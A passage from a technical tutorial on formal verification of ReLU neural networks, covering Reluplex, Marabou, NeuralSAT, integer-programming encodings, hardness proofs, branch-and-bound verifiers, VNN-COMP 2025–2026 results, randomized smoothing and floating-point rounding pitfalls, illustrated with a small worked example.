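DPLL(T), the usual architecture for SMT solvers, has two parts. A SAT solver picks truth values for some of the statements, for example that z1 ≥ 0 is true, and works out their logical consequences. A theory solver then checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold at once. If they cannot, the SAT solver undoes a choice and tries another. The search ends when the theory solver accepts a complete set of choices, or when no choices remain.

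In this scheme, a ReLU becomes the statement that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. With one such statement per unit, a general-purpose solver tends to go through the combinations one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead extended the simplex method for linear constraints so that the theory solver could handle ReLUs directly.

### How Reluplex works

Simplex gives each variable a current value, a lower limit and an upper limit. It keeps the equations in a tableau, which writes some of the variables, called basic, as weighted sums of the others. With s for class B's score, a tableau for the small network is

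z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

s = h1 + h2.

(The Reluplex paper starts from a slightly larger tableau, with an auxiliary variable for each equation.) The solver can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones, so the equations always hold. If a basic variable is outside its limits, the solver pivots by swapping it with a non-basic variable from the same row that has room to move, then brings the first variable back to its limit. If no non-basic variable in the row has room to move, the constraints have no solution.

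The three equations do not connect z1 to h1, or z2 to h2. Reluplex records these as ReLU pairs and temporarily lets them violate h = ReLU(z). Once every variable is within its limits, it picks a violated pair and repairs it by setting either h to ReLU(z) or z to h. If the variable it needs to change is basic, it pivots first. The repair may break another pair or push a variable outside its limits, so the process repeats.

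Repairs alone might go on forever, so Reluplex counts them and, when one pair has needed too many, splits the query into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z ≤ 0. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five in their experiments. The procedure terminates because, in the worst case, it splits on every unit, and ordinary simplex can finish each case.

### A run on the small network

At ε = 0.6, the query is whether s exceeds 1 anywhere in the square. To avoid a strict inequality, suppose we require s ≥ 1.1, so that any solution clearly violates the property. All variables start at zero.

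| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | s | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is too small |
| Pivot s with h1, raise s to 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | first pair |
| Pivot z1 with x1, set z1 to h1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | x1 is too large, second pair |
| Pivot x1 with x2, lower x1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | second pair |
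| Pivot z2 with z1, set z2 to h2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | first pair |
| Pivot h1 with s, set h1 to ReLU(z1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | nothing |

The run ends at (0.6, 0.6), the counterexample from the first section, without any case split.

A different repair after the fourth row would have led to a split. If Reluplex had raised h2 to 0.1 instead, h1 would have dropped to 1.0, because s stays at 1.1, and the first pair would have broken. Lowering z1 to 1.0 to fix that pair would have raised z2 to 0.2, making the second pair wrong by 0.1 again. Further repairs of this kind would have left the same gap each time until the threshold forced a split. Both cases of that split contain a counterexample.

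### Bounds that fix units without a split

A tableau row also gives bounds, by the same arithmetic as interval bound propagation, but pivoting rewrites the rows, so bounds on the output can tighten bounds on earlier units. At ε = 0.4, each hidden unit is at most 0.8, and a counterexample needs s > 1. The rewritten row h1 = s − h2 then gives h1 > 0.2, so the first unit must be on in any counterexample, and by the same argument so must the second. With both on, s = 2·x1 ≤ 0.8, which contradicts s > 1, so Reluplex has proved the property without splitting.

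This worked because the negated property tightened the bounds, whereas the forward bounds in the previous section did not use that property. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed the rest as active or inactive. If a lower bound exceeds an upper bound, the current case is impossible. Reluplex then backtracks to the split that caused the contradiction, which can undo several levels of splitting at once.

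### The ACAS Xu experiments

ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft whether to turn, stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Its designers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Reluplex was developed on these networks, whereas earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

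Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, all of which had solutions, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, solved three, each in about a second, and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

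They then checked ten properties that engineers would want the system to have. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four, using about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. Another query produced an input for which a network's output differed from the original table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

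For local robustness they took one network, five arbitrary inputs and five ℓ∞ radii. These are the results for three of the inputs, with times in seconds:

| Input | Radius 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | violated, 135 | violated, 239 | violated, 24 | proved, 609 | proved, 57 |
| Point 3 | proved, 863 | proved, 436 | proved, 99 | proved, 53 | proved, 1 |
| Point 5 | proved, 14,560 | proved, 4,344 | proved, 1,331 | proved, 221 | proved, 6 |

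For point 5, a tenfold increase in the radius raised the time from six seconds to four hours. Most units are stable in a small ball, and enlarging the ball makes more of them unstable. At radius 0.025, the slowest proof was for point 1, whose true limit is between 0.025 and 0.05. Three inputs are too few to establish that proofs slow down near the limit, but Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, also say that running time becomes prohibitive near the decision boundary.

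Katz and colleagues report in their companion paper on robustness definitions that running the parts of a query in parallel cut one proof from more than ten hours on a single machine to about two and a half hours on five.

### What Marabou and NeuralSAT changed

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, but its current version uses a different procedure by default, DeepSoI (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). DeepSoI adds up the errors of all the ReLU pairs and searches the convex relaxation for a point with a total of zero, which is a counterexample. At the relaxation's worst case for the small network at ε = 0.4, each hidden unit is 0.2 above its true value, so the total is 0.4. The total can fall to 0.2 if s only just exceeds 1, but no further. When the search gets stuck like this, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

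The new version also runs DeepPoly bounds at each new search state, so that each split tightens the triangles for the next one. Splits and backtracking now change only the limits of existing variables and never add equations to the tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. At that time they were still working on conflict-driven clause learning, which SAT solvers had relied on for decades.

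When a set of choices fails, a solver with clause learning works out which of them were responsible and records a clause that forbids that combination. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex, and an early verifier called Planet, lost most of this benefit when they moved the ReLUs into the theory solver. Their own verifier, NeuralSAT, moves the choices back. It has one true/false variable per ReLU and a theory solver that combines linear programming with bounds of the kind described in the previous section. On the small network at ε = 0.4, a run could go like this:

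1. With no choices made, the bound on the margin is −0.2, so the query is undecided.
2. NeuralSAT tries the first unit off. Class B's score is then at most 0.8, so the case fails, and NeuralSAT learns that the first unit is on.
3. The bound is still −0.2. NeuralSAT tries the second unit off, which also fails, and learns that the second unit is on.
4. With both on, class B's score is 2·x1, at most 0.8. This fails too, and no choice is left to undo, so the property is proved.

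Plain case splitting would have visited the same cases, but learning helps in larger searches. If a failure twenty choices deep depends on only two units, the learned clause rules out that pair of states whatever the states of the other units. NeuralSAT also sometimes restarts, dropping its choices but keeping the clauses, so that it can try the units in a better order. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems NeuralSAT solved on a hard benchmark by 53%. NeuralSAT also did much better than the version of Marabou available at the time, which computed bounds but learned no clauses.

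Clauses can also carry over between queries. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) added this reuse to Marabou for series of related queries, such as the binary search for the largest robust radius. They prove that a conflict stays valid when the ball shrinks, because a combination of states with no counterexample in the larger ball has none in the smaller one. A conflict can fail when the ball grows. In the small network, there is no counterexample with the first unit off at ε = 0.4, but at ε = 0.6 the corner (0.6, −0.6) is one. The speedups reached 1.9 times, which is useful but modest for an exponential search.

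### One ReLU as an integer constraint

The other route to an exact answer is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding below comes from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For an unstable unit with input z between l and u and output h, it adds a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

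- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third line forces h to zero, the second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth has no effect. If a = 1, the second and fourth lines force h = z, the first requires z ≥ 0, and the third has no effect. So the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. For the small network at ε = 0.4, where l = −0.8 and u = 0.8, the whole problem is

```
minimise   1 − h1 − h2
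subject to −0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4,   −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4
           h1 ≥ 0,   h1 ≥ x1 + x2
           h1 ≤ 0.8·a1,   h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 0.8(1 − a1)
           h2 ≥ 0,   h2 ≥ x1 − x2
           h2 ≤ 0.8·a2,   h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 0.8(1 − a2)
           a1, a2 ∈ {0, 1}
```

A MILP solver first lets a1 and a2 take any value from 0 to 1. This restores the triangle relaxation of each ReLU, so the minimum is again −0.2, at (0.4, 0) with a1 = a2 = 0.75. Since 0.75 is not an integer, the solver branches on a1. With a1 = 0 the minimum is 0.2, so that branch needs no more work. With a1 = 1 the minimum is still −0.2, so the solver branches on a2 and gets a minimum of 0.2 for both values. After solving five linear programs, the solver has established that the smallest margin is exactly 0.2.

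### Why tight bounds decide the speed

The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, however loose. Many formulations therefore use one large constant, usually written M, for both −l and u. Bosman and colleagues, for example, use M = 100 when their exporter finds no upper limit for a variable. With that value for both units of the small network, the first linear program gives a margin of −99.4. Setting a1 = 0 improves it only to −49.4, so the solver can no longer close that branch and has to examine all four combinations of states. In a large network, a relaxation this loose would make the solver rely almost entirely on enumerating combinations.

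Tight bounds also reduce the number of binary variables, since a unit shown to be stable needs none. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval bounds, which are fast to compute, and solve linear programs for tighter bounds only on units that the interval bounds don't prove stable. They also drop any class whose score provably stays below another's.

They tested these measures by removing them one at a time, on a convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.1. With all of them in place, an image took 3.5 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent computing the bounds, and the final MILP took 0.08 seconds. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of only those in the ball, the final MILP took 56 seconds and its search tree grew from about 2 nodes to 650. Replacing l and u with a single constant, the larger of −l and u, raised the total to more than an hour per image,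 even though this is the smallest constant that can replace both.

Gurobi's poor result in the earlier comparison with Reluplex may be partly due to its encoding, in which Katz and colleagues used a very large M. Tjeng and colleagues reported that their verifier found the nearest adversarial example on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, though they took the Reluplex times from another paper.

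### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MILP verifier was the first to determine the exact share of MNIST test images at which a network is not robust. The table gives its results at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, with a time limit of 20 minutes per image. The percentages include images that the network misclassifies even when unaltered.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time (s) | Violated, found by PGD (%) | Violated, found by MILP (%) | Not proved by MILP (%) |
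|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, on one-pass bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 | 2.62 | 2.73 | 2.74 |
| Small convolutional, on one-pass bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Small convolutional, on PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 | 4.10 | 4.21 | 7.21 |
| Two layers of 200, on PGD attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 9.74 |
| One layer of 500, on semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312.4 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 |

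Where the last two columns agree, the solver reached a verdict on every image. The number of unstable units predicts the solving time much better than the total number of ReLUs, which is a poor predictor. The slowest network has 500 ReLUs and the fastest has 4,804, and the two small convolutional networks differ almost fortyfold in time despite having the same architecture.

The same verifier handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at radius 8/255 and timed out on 0.31% of the images. That network had been trained for easy verification and misclassified 73% of the unaltered images, so the result shows that the method scales more than it shows a usable classifier. A complete verifier with a time limit can also fail on images that an incomplete one proves robust. On the network trained on semidefinite bounds, an earlier semidefinite verifier had proved robustness for 372 images on which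 the MILP timed out.

### Encoding a logical formula in ReLUs

All these methods can take exponential time in the worst case, and any complete verifier probably will too, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a fast method that works on every instance would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

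The proof encodes one of those problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n true/false variables and m clauses. Each clause contains three literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. Katz and colleagues represent true as 1 and false as 0, and compute each clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), where the q's are its literals. This gives 1 if any literal is true and 0 otherwise.

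The difficulty is that a network's inputs are real numbers. If every input is ½, each clause has the value 1 even when the formula has no solution. The paper adds a further condition to exclude such inputs, but as printed it doesn't, because ½ satisfies that condition too. Later constructions avoid the problem. The one in Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns each input x into two values:

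true(x) = 2·ReLU(x − ½) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

false(x) = 2·ReLU(½ − x) − 2·ReLU(−x)

The first rises from 0 at x = ½ to 1 at x = 1, and the second falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = ½. The value of a clause is the sum of its three literals' values, capped at 1, which takes two more ReLUs. The output is the sum over all clauses, which equals the number of satisfied clauses when every input is 0 or 1. Wurm proves that no real input gives a larger output than the 0/1 input it rounds to. For the clause "p or q or not r", the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) gives 0.8, while its rounded version (1, 0, 0) gives 1.

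This converts into a local robustness query. Let the output be class B's score and give class A the constant score m − ½. Take the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ centred at (½, …, ½), which is the cube of inputs between 0 and 1. At the centre, class B scores 0, so the network predicts A. If the formula has a solution, class B scores m somewhere in the cube, which violates the property. If it has none, class B never scores above m − 1 in the cube, so the network is robust there. The network has only 4n + 2m hidden units, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also decide every 3-SAT formula quickly. Rescaling the first layer's weights gives the same result for any other radius.

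### Hard instances and typical ones

The theorem concerns the hardest networks, which in the proof are built to encode a formula. Trained networks may be much easier. In the experiments above, a solver handles networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs in under a minute per image, but it often fails on one with 500.

Adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification easy in general, although similar noise makes simplex fast on average, even on problems specially built to slow it down. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers a setting where an adversary chooses the network, then independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias. He proves that no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every such network,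 unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, which most researchers doubt. This holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and at most three inputs to each unit.

The proof uses formulas in which either all m clauses can be true at once or at most nine tenths of them can. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian's network has four ReLUs per clause, plus one that has no effect before noise is added, and its largest output is a third of the number of clauses that can be true together. The largest outputs for the two kinds of formula therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold, each at least m/60 away from it. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but its expected size is at most about m/110, so the answer stays the same with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8). An ordinary 3-SAT encoding would not give this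 guarantee, because a single clause can decide the answer and the noise from thousands of weights could outweigh that clause's effect.

Soltanalian states that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and training might never produce a similar one.

Verification remains hard even when inputs are restricted from real numbers to finitely many values. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer for networks that compute in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic of finite width, as deployed networks do. Verifying these networks is PSPACE-complete when specifications are written as conditions on bits, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. However, such specifications can express more than a norm ball and a winning class, so the result doesn't by itself show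 how hard it is to check local robustness in machine arithmetic.

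## Branch and bound, and the networks it can handle

Reluplex and the integer-programming verifiers run simplex or solve a linear program for every case they examine. The fastest current tools also split the problem into cases, but they bound each case with backward linear propagation. These bounds can be looser, so the search may need more cases, but a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. In their report on the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on this design. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this design ranked highest again.

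### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at the start contains only the whole ball. It then repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of cases from the list, usually the ones with the lowest bounds.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each case.
3. Discard every case whose bound is at least zero.
4. Run the network on the input that minimises each remaining bound. If that input is in the ball and its margin is negative, stop with "violated".
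5. Split each remaining case in two and return both halves to the list.

An empty list means "proved". If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown", although the lowest bound among the open cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin over the whole ball.

A split either fixes one unstable ReLU as on or off, or cuts the range of one input. For the small network at ε = 0.4, splitting on x1 + x2 and then on x1 − x2 gives this search:

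| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value in the square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.2 − x1 | −0.2 | split |
| First unit off | 0.6 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.2 | proved |
| First unit on | 0.6 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.2 | split |
| First on, second off | 1 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 | proved |
| Both on | 1 − 2·x1 | 0.2 | proved |

The three final cases each have a margin of at least 0.2, so the property holds. The integer-programming solver in the previous section went through the same five cases but solved a linear program for each one, whereas here each case takes one backward pass.

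Splitting inputs also works. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives a bound of about 0.47 for the left half and −0.07 for the right half. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.2 gives 0.28 and 0.04, which completes the proof with three boxes.

Input splitting can fail to finish when the smallest margin is exactly zero. At ε = 0.5, the first unit is on throughout the box of width w in the top right corner of the square, but x1 − x2 ranges from −w to w, so the second unit is unstable and the bound on the margin is −w/2. This bound is negative however small the box becomes, and no counterexample exists. Splitting on the two ReLUs proves the property at this radius with the same three cases as before. Input splitting also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since cutting each of d ranges once produces 2ᵈ boxes.

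### Carrying a split into the bound

Fixing the first unit as on adds the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 0, which cuts diagonally across the square. The closed formula for the minimum of a linear function over a norm ball does not account for this condition. Leaving it out did not change the minima in the table above, because each occurred at a point that already satisfied the conditions of its case.

Enforcing the split conditions does matter for other functions. In the square of radius 0.5, z1 = x1 + x2 ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a later layer computes h1 − z1/2, which equals |z1|/2 and is never negative. With the unit on, this expression is z1/2, and its minimum over the square is −0.5, at (−0.5, −0.5). But z1 = −1 there, so the unit is off at that point. With the unit off, the expression is −z1/2, and its minimum over the square is also −0.5, at (0.5, 0.5). There are no more ReLUs to split, and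 the bound is still 0.5 below the true minimum of 0. A verifier that ignored the split conditions would therefore not be complete.

β-CROWN, published in 2021, solves this with Lagrange multipliers. For a unit fixed as on, it subtracts βj·zj from the expression it is bounding, with βj ≥ 0. Every input in the case has zj ≥ 0, so the subtraction can only lower the value, and the result is still a valid lower bound. For a unit fixed as off, it adds βj·zj instead. In the example, the expression with the unit on becomes (1/2 − β)·z1, and choosing β = 1/2 raises the bound from −0.5 to the true minimum of 0.

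In the backward pass this changes one coefficient per split unit. If λj is the coefficient of hj, then the coefficient of zj becomes

- λj − βj, if the unit is on;
- βj, if the unit is off.

The pass then continues to the input as usual, with almost the same amount of computation. Any non-negative multipliers β give a valid bound, so the verifier can improve them by gradient steps together with the lower slopes α. With the limits on the hidden units fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with triangles and split conditions. If a case contains no inputs, increasing the multipliers raises the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard that case too.

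### Choosing what to split

A poor split doubles the number of cases and leaves the bounds where they were. Bounding both halves of every possible split would settle the choice, but a large network has too many candidates, so verifiers score them cheaply first. A natural score for an unstable unit is

|λj| · (−lj·uj)/(uj − lj),

which is the constant that the unit's upper line contributes to the bound and that disappears once the unit is fixed. The verifier can then bound both halves for a short list of high-scoring candidates and keep the split whose worse half has the highest bound.

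Both ReLUs in the small network score 0.4 at ε = 0.4, so the cheap score can't separate them. Bounding the halves gives:

| First split | Bounds of the two halves |
|---|---|
| x1 at 0 | 0.47 and −0.07 |
| x2 at 0 | −0.07 and −0.07 |
| First ReLU | 0.20 and −0.20 |
| Second ReLU | 0.20 and −0.20 |

Cutting x1 is the best choice because no other split gives a better bound on its worse half, and the cut also completes the proof on one half. But the rule is based only on the next split, and two well-chosen splits of either kind complete the whole proof.

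### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes false behaviours from the relaxation. GCP-CROWN (2022) adds such inequalities to backward propagation with further multipliers. In the small network at ε = 0.4, the joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8 is a cut. Since h1 + h2 − 0.8 is never positive, adding γ(h1 + h2 − 0.8) to the margin, for any γ ≥ 0, gives a valid lower bound. With γ = 1, the hidden units cancel and the bound is 0.2, which proves the property without a split. Useful cuts are hard to find, and GCP-CROWN takes them from an integer-programming solver.

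BICCOS (2024) derives cuts from cases the search has already proved. Let a1 and a2 each be 1 when their unit is on and 0 when it is off. Once the verifier has proved the case "first on, second off", any counterexample must satisfy a1 ≤ a2. One of NeuralSAT's learned clauses would contain the same information, but the linear inequality can also tighten the bounds in other branches.

The α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify for the 2025 competition. It removes the parts of a case that the current bound already proves and uses what remains to tighten the limits on hidden units. On the small network, clipping alone is enough to prove robustness at ε = 0.4. The first bound there is 0.2 − x1, so a counterexample would need x1 > 0.2. Clipping the square to the strip where x1 is between 0.2 and 0.4 raises each hidden unit's lower limit from −0.8 to −0.2, and the new bound on the margin is 0.04. The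 team reports, in an account that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, that clipping reduced the problem size and the total running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify a controller's stability.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The competition runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a graphics processor. The sum of the time limits on a benchmark, which is a set of related queries, may not exceed six hours, and a tool gets nothing extra for finishing early. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 there and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. These are the totals for seven of the tools:

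| Tool | 2025, out of 1,600 | 2026, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2344.0 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 2278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1055.5 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | 665.3 |

Relative scoring makes small differences in these totals hard to interpret. α,β-CROWN missed 33.1 points in 2025, 32.1 of them on one benchmark of CIFAR-100 images, on which NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200. When the organisers rescored the results with a small numerical tolerance for counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and α,β-CROWN's total became exactly 1600.

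Vibecheck came second in its first year. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 regular-track queries, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline, useful for judging how much splitting contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the query. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. A simple attack therefore finds most of the known counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed more than CROWN and α-CROWN. The comparison isn't controlled, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN uses cuts and integer programming in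 addition to splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

Verification methods have become much faster on ACAS Xu since Reluplex, which needed days for a single property. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

Image classifiers trained to be verifiable are harder. For a new benchmark in 2026, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. These are the two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, in percentages of all test images:

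| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| Wider version | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |

The wider network has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two. The share of images it classifies correctly and robustly lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, while the other network's share lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 queries from the six networks, many of them slow or unsolved, and the best tool solved 38 of them.

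### Why parameter counts mislead

VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. In 2025 α,β-CROWN resolved all 18 queries about it, proving 17 and finding a counterexample for the other. The same tool resolved only 125 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

The queries differ in ways that matter more than network size. Those for VGG-16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel changes, most units in the early layers keep their exact values, and many later ones may stay stable. The transformer queries allow all 3,072 inputs to move by 1/255. The transformer benchmark also leaves out images on which a strong attack succeeded or a simple bound was enough to prove robustness, so only harder queries remain. Each transformer query had a limit of 100 seconds,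 while the six-hour cap for VGG-16 allows an average of 20 minutes per query.

The type of network also matters. Fixing the state of every ReLU in a transformer doesn't make the network affine, because its attention layers multiply computed values by each other and apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. Further splits only narrow the ranges on which a verifier has to approximate curved functions. nnenum, which handles ReLU networks, answered 15 of the 18 VGG-16 queries without a graphics processor.

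The competition's lattice networks are another example. They have up to 67 million parameters, but most of these are zero, and the networks have only two inputs. In 2025, five of the seven tools answered all 32 queries about them correctly.

A benchmark called Relusplitter changes the number of unstable units while leaving the function the same. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always on. Since

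z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

two unstable units and a constant can replace it without changing any output. The property is exactly as true as before, but a verifier now has more cases to consider.

### Choosing a verifier

Rankings are a reasonable place to start, but they average over very different problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* (NNV here stands for neural network verification) found that the leading verifiers complement each other more than any one of them dominates. In the fully connected category of the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many queries that the other did not. There may be less to gain from combining verifiers now, since α,β-CROWN scored almost 98% of the available points in 2026, though benchmark totals don't show which queries each tool solved.

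For a particular network and property, the following order avoids unnecessary work:

1. Run an attack and one round of fast bounds. SuperSimple's results suggest that this settles a good share of queries, and the bounds also show which units are unstable.
2. Count the inputs that the property allows to change. With up to about ten, use a tool that splits inputs, whatever the size of the network. PyRAT does this for small problems and switches to splitting ReLUs on larger networks.
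3. Check the activation functions. If they are all ReLUs, a complete verifier can reach an exact answer by fixing units. With sigmoid, softmax or products of variables, choose a tool that has relaxations for them, such as α,β-CROWN or PyRAT, and expect more "unknown" verdicts.
4. With many inputs, use the number of unstable units to choose the method. For a few dozen, integer programming with tight bounds is often enough, and α,β-CROWN has a mode for this. For hundreds or thousands, use branch and bound on a graphics processor.
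5. Match the tool to the time limit. Startup alone took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds in 2026, which matters for thousands of short queries. If hours are available for each query, running two verifiers with different methods is a better use of them than running one for twice as long.

The thresholds of ten inputs and a few dozen units are rules of thumb, and a trial on a few queries is more reliable. Tuning also affects the result. The NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning, whereas many other tools come with settings for each benchmark.

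### When the network is too large

If no verifier finishes, one can prove a weaker property, with a smaller radius or fewer inputs allowed to change, or accept a probabilistic guarantee. NNV and its successor n2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which runs the network on sampled inputs and estimates a region that will contain the output for a new random input with a stated probability. This method scales to large networks but gives little information about rare failures. A guarantee that holds for 99% of random inputs still allows the whole strip of counterexamples in the small network at radius 0.51.

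Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every input in a ball, but for a different classifier. Let f be the original network. The smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, runs f on the result, and returns the class that f would give most often. If f returns class A with probability at least p > 1/2 when the noise is centred at x, then g returns A at every point within ℓ2 distance

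σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Shifting the centre of the noise by a small distance changes the probability of any outcome by a limited amount. The worst case is an f whose class boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the shift, and the formula is exact for that case.

For the small network at (0, 0) with σ = 0.25, the probability of class A is about 0.975, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.97, or about 0.49. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If 9,754 of 10,000 noisy runs returned A, the true probability would be at least 0.970 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius would fall to about 0.47. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampling was misleading, not the share of inputs that may fail.

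The method only runs the network forwards, so depth, activation type and the number of unstable units don't matter. But the certificate applies to the smoothed network g, not to the original network f. At (0.499, 0), for example, f returns A and g returns B. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which needs many runs of f for each prediction, and f has to be accurate on noisy inputs. The guarantee is also naturally an ℓ2 one. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r has radius r/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2.3/255.

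## Checking that a verdict can be trusted

A verifier's soundness proof usually covers an algorithm that computes with real numbers, but the verdict comes from a program that rounds its results, may contain bugs, and reads an exported copy of the network. Any of these can lead to a "proved" verdict for a deployed network that misclassifies inputs in the ball.

### Rounding when the margin is zero

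Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant binary digits: 53 in double precision, 24 in single precision and 11 in half precision. Each operation normally rounds its result to the nearest number the format can represent. At ε = 0.5 the small network's smallest margin is exactly 0, so even a tiny rounding error can change the verdict.

The proof at ε = 0.5 is correct for the network on real numbers but wrong for a program that stores the hidden units in half precision and adds them in single precision, a common arrangement on graphics processors. At the input (0.5, 1027/4096), on the right-hand edge of the square, the first hidden unit should be 3075/4096, but 3075 has 12 binary digits, so half precision rounds the value to 3076/4096. The second is 1021/4096, which half precision stores exactly. Class B's score is then 4097/4096, and B wins by 1/4096. If the program also did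 the final addition in half precision, the score would round to exactly 1 and the tie would pass.

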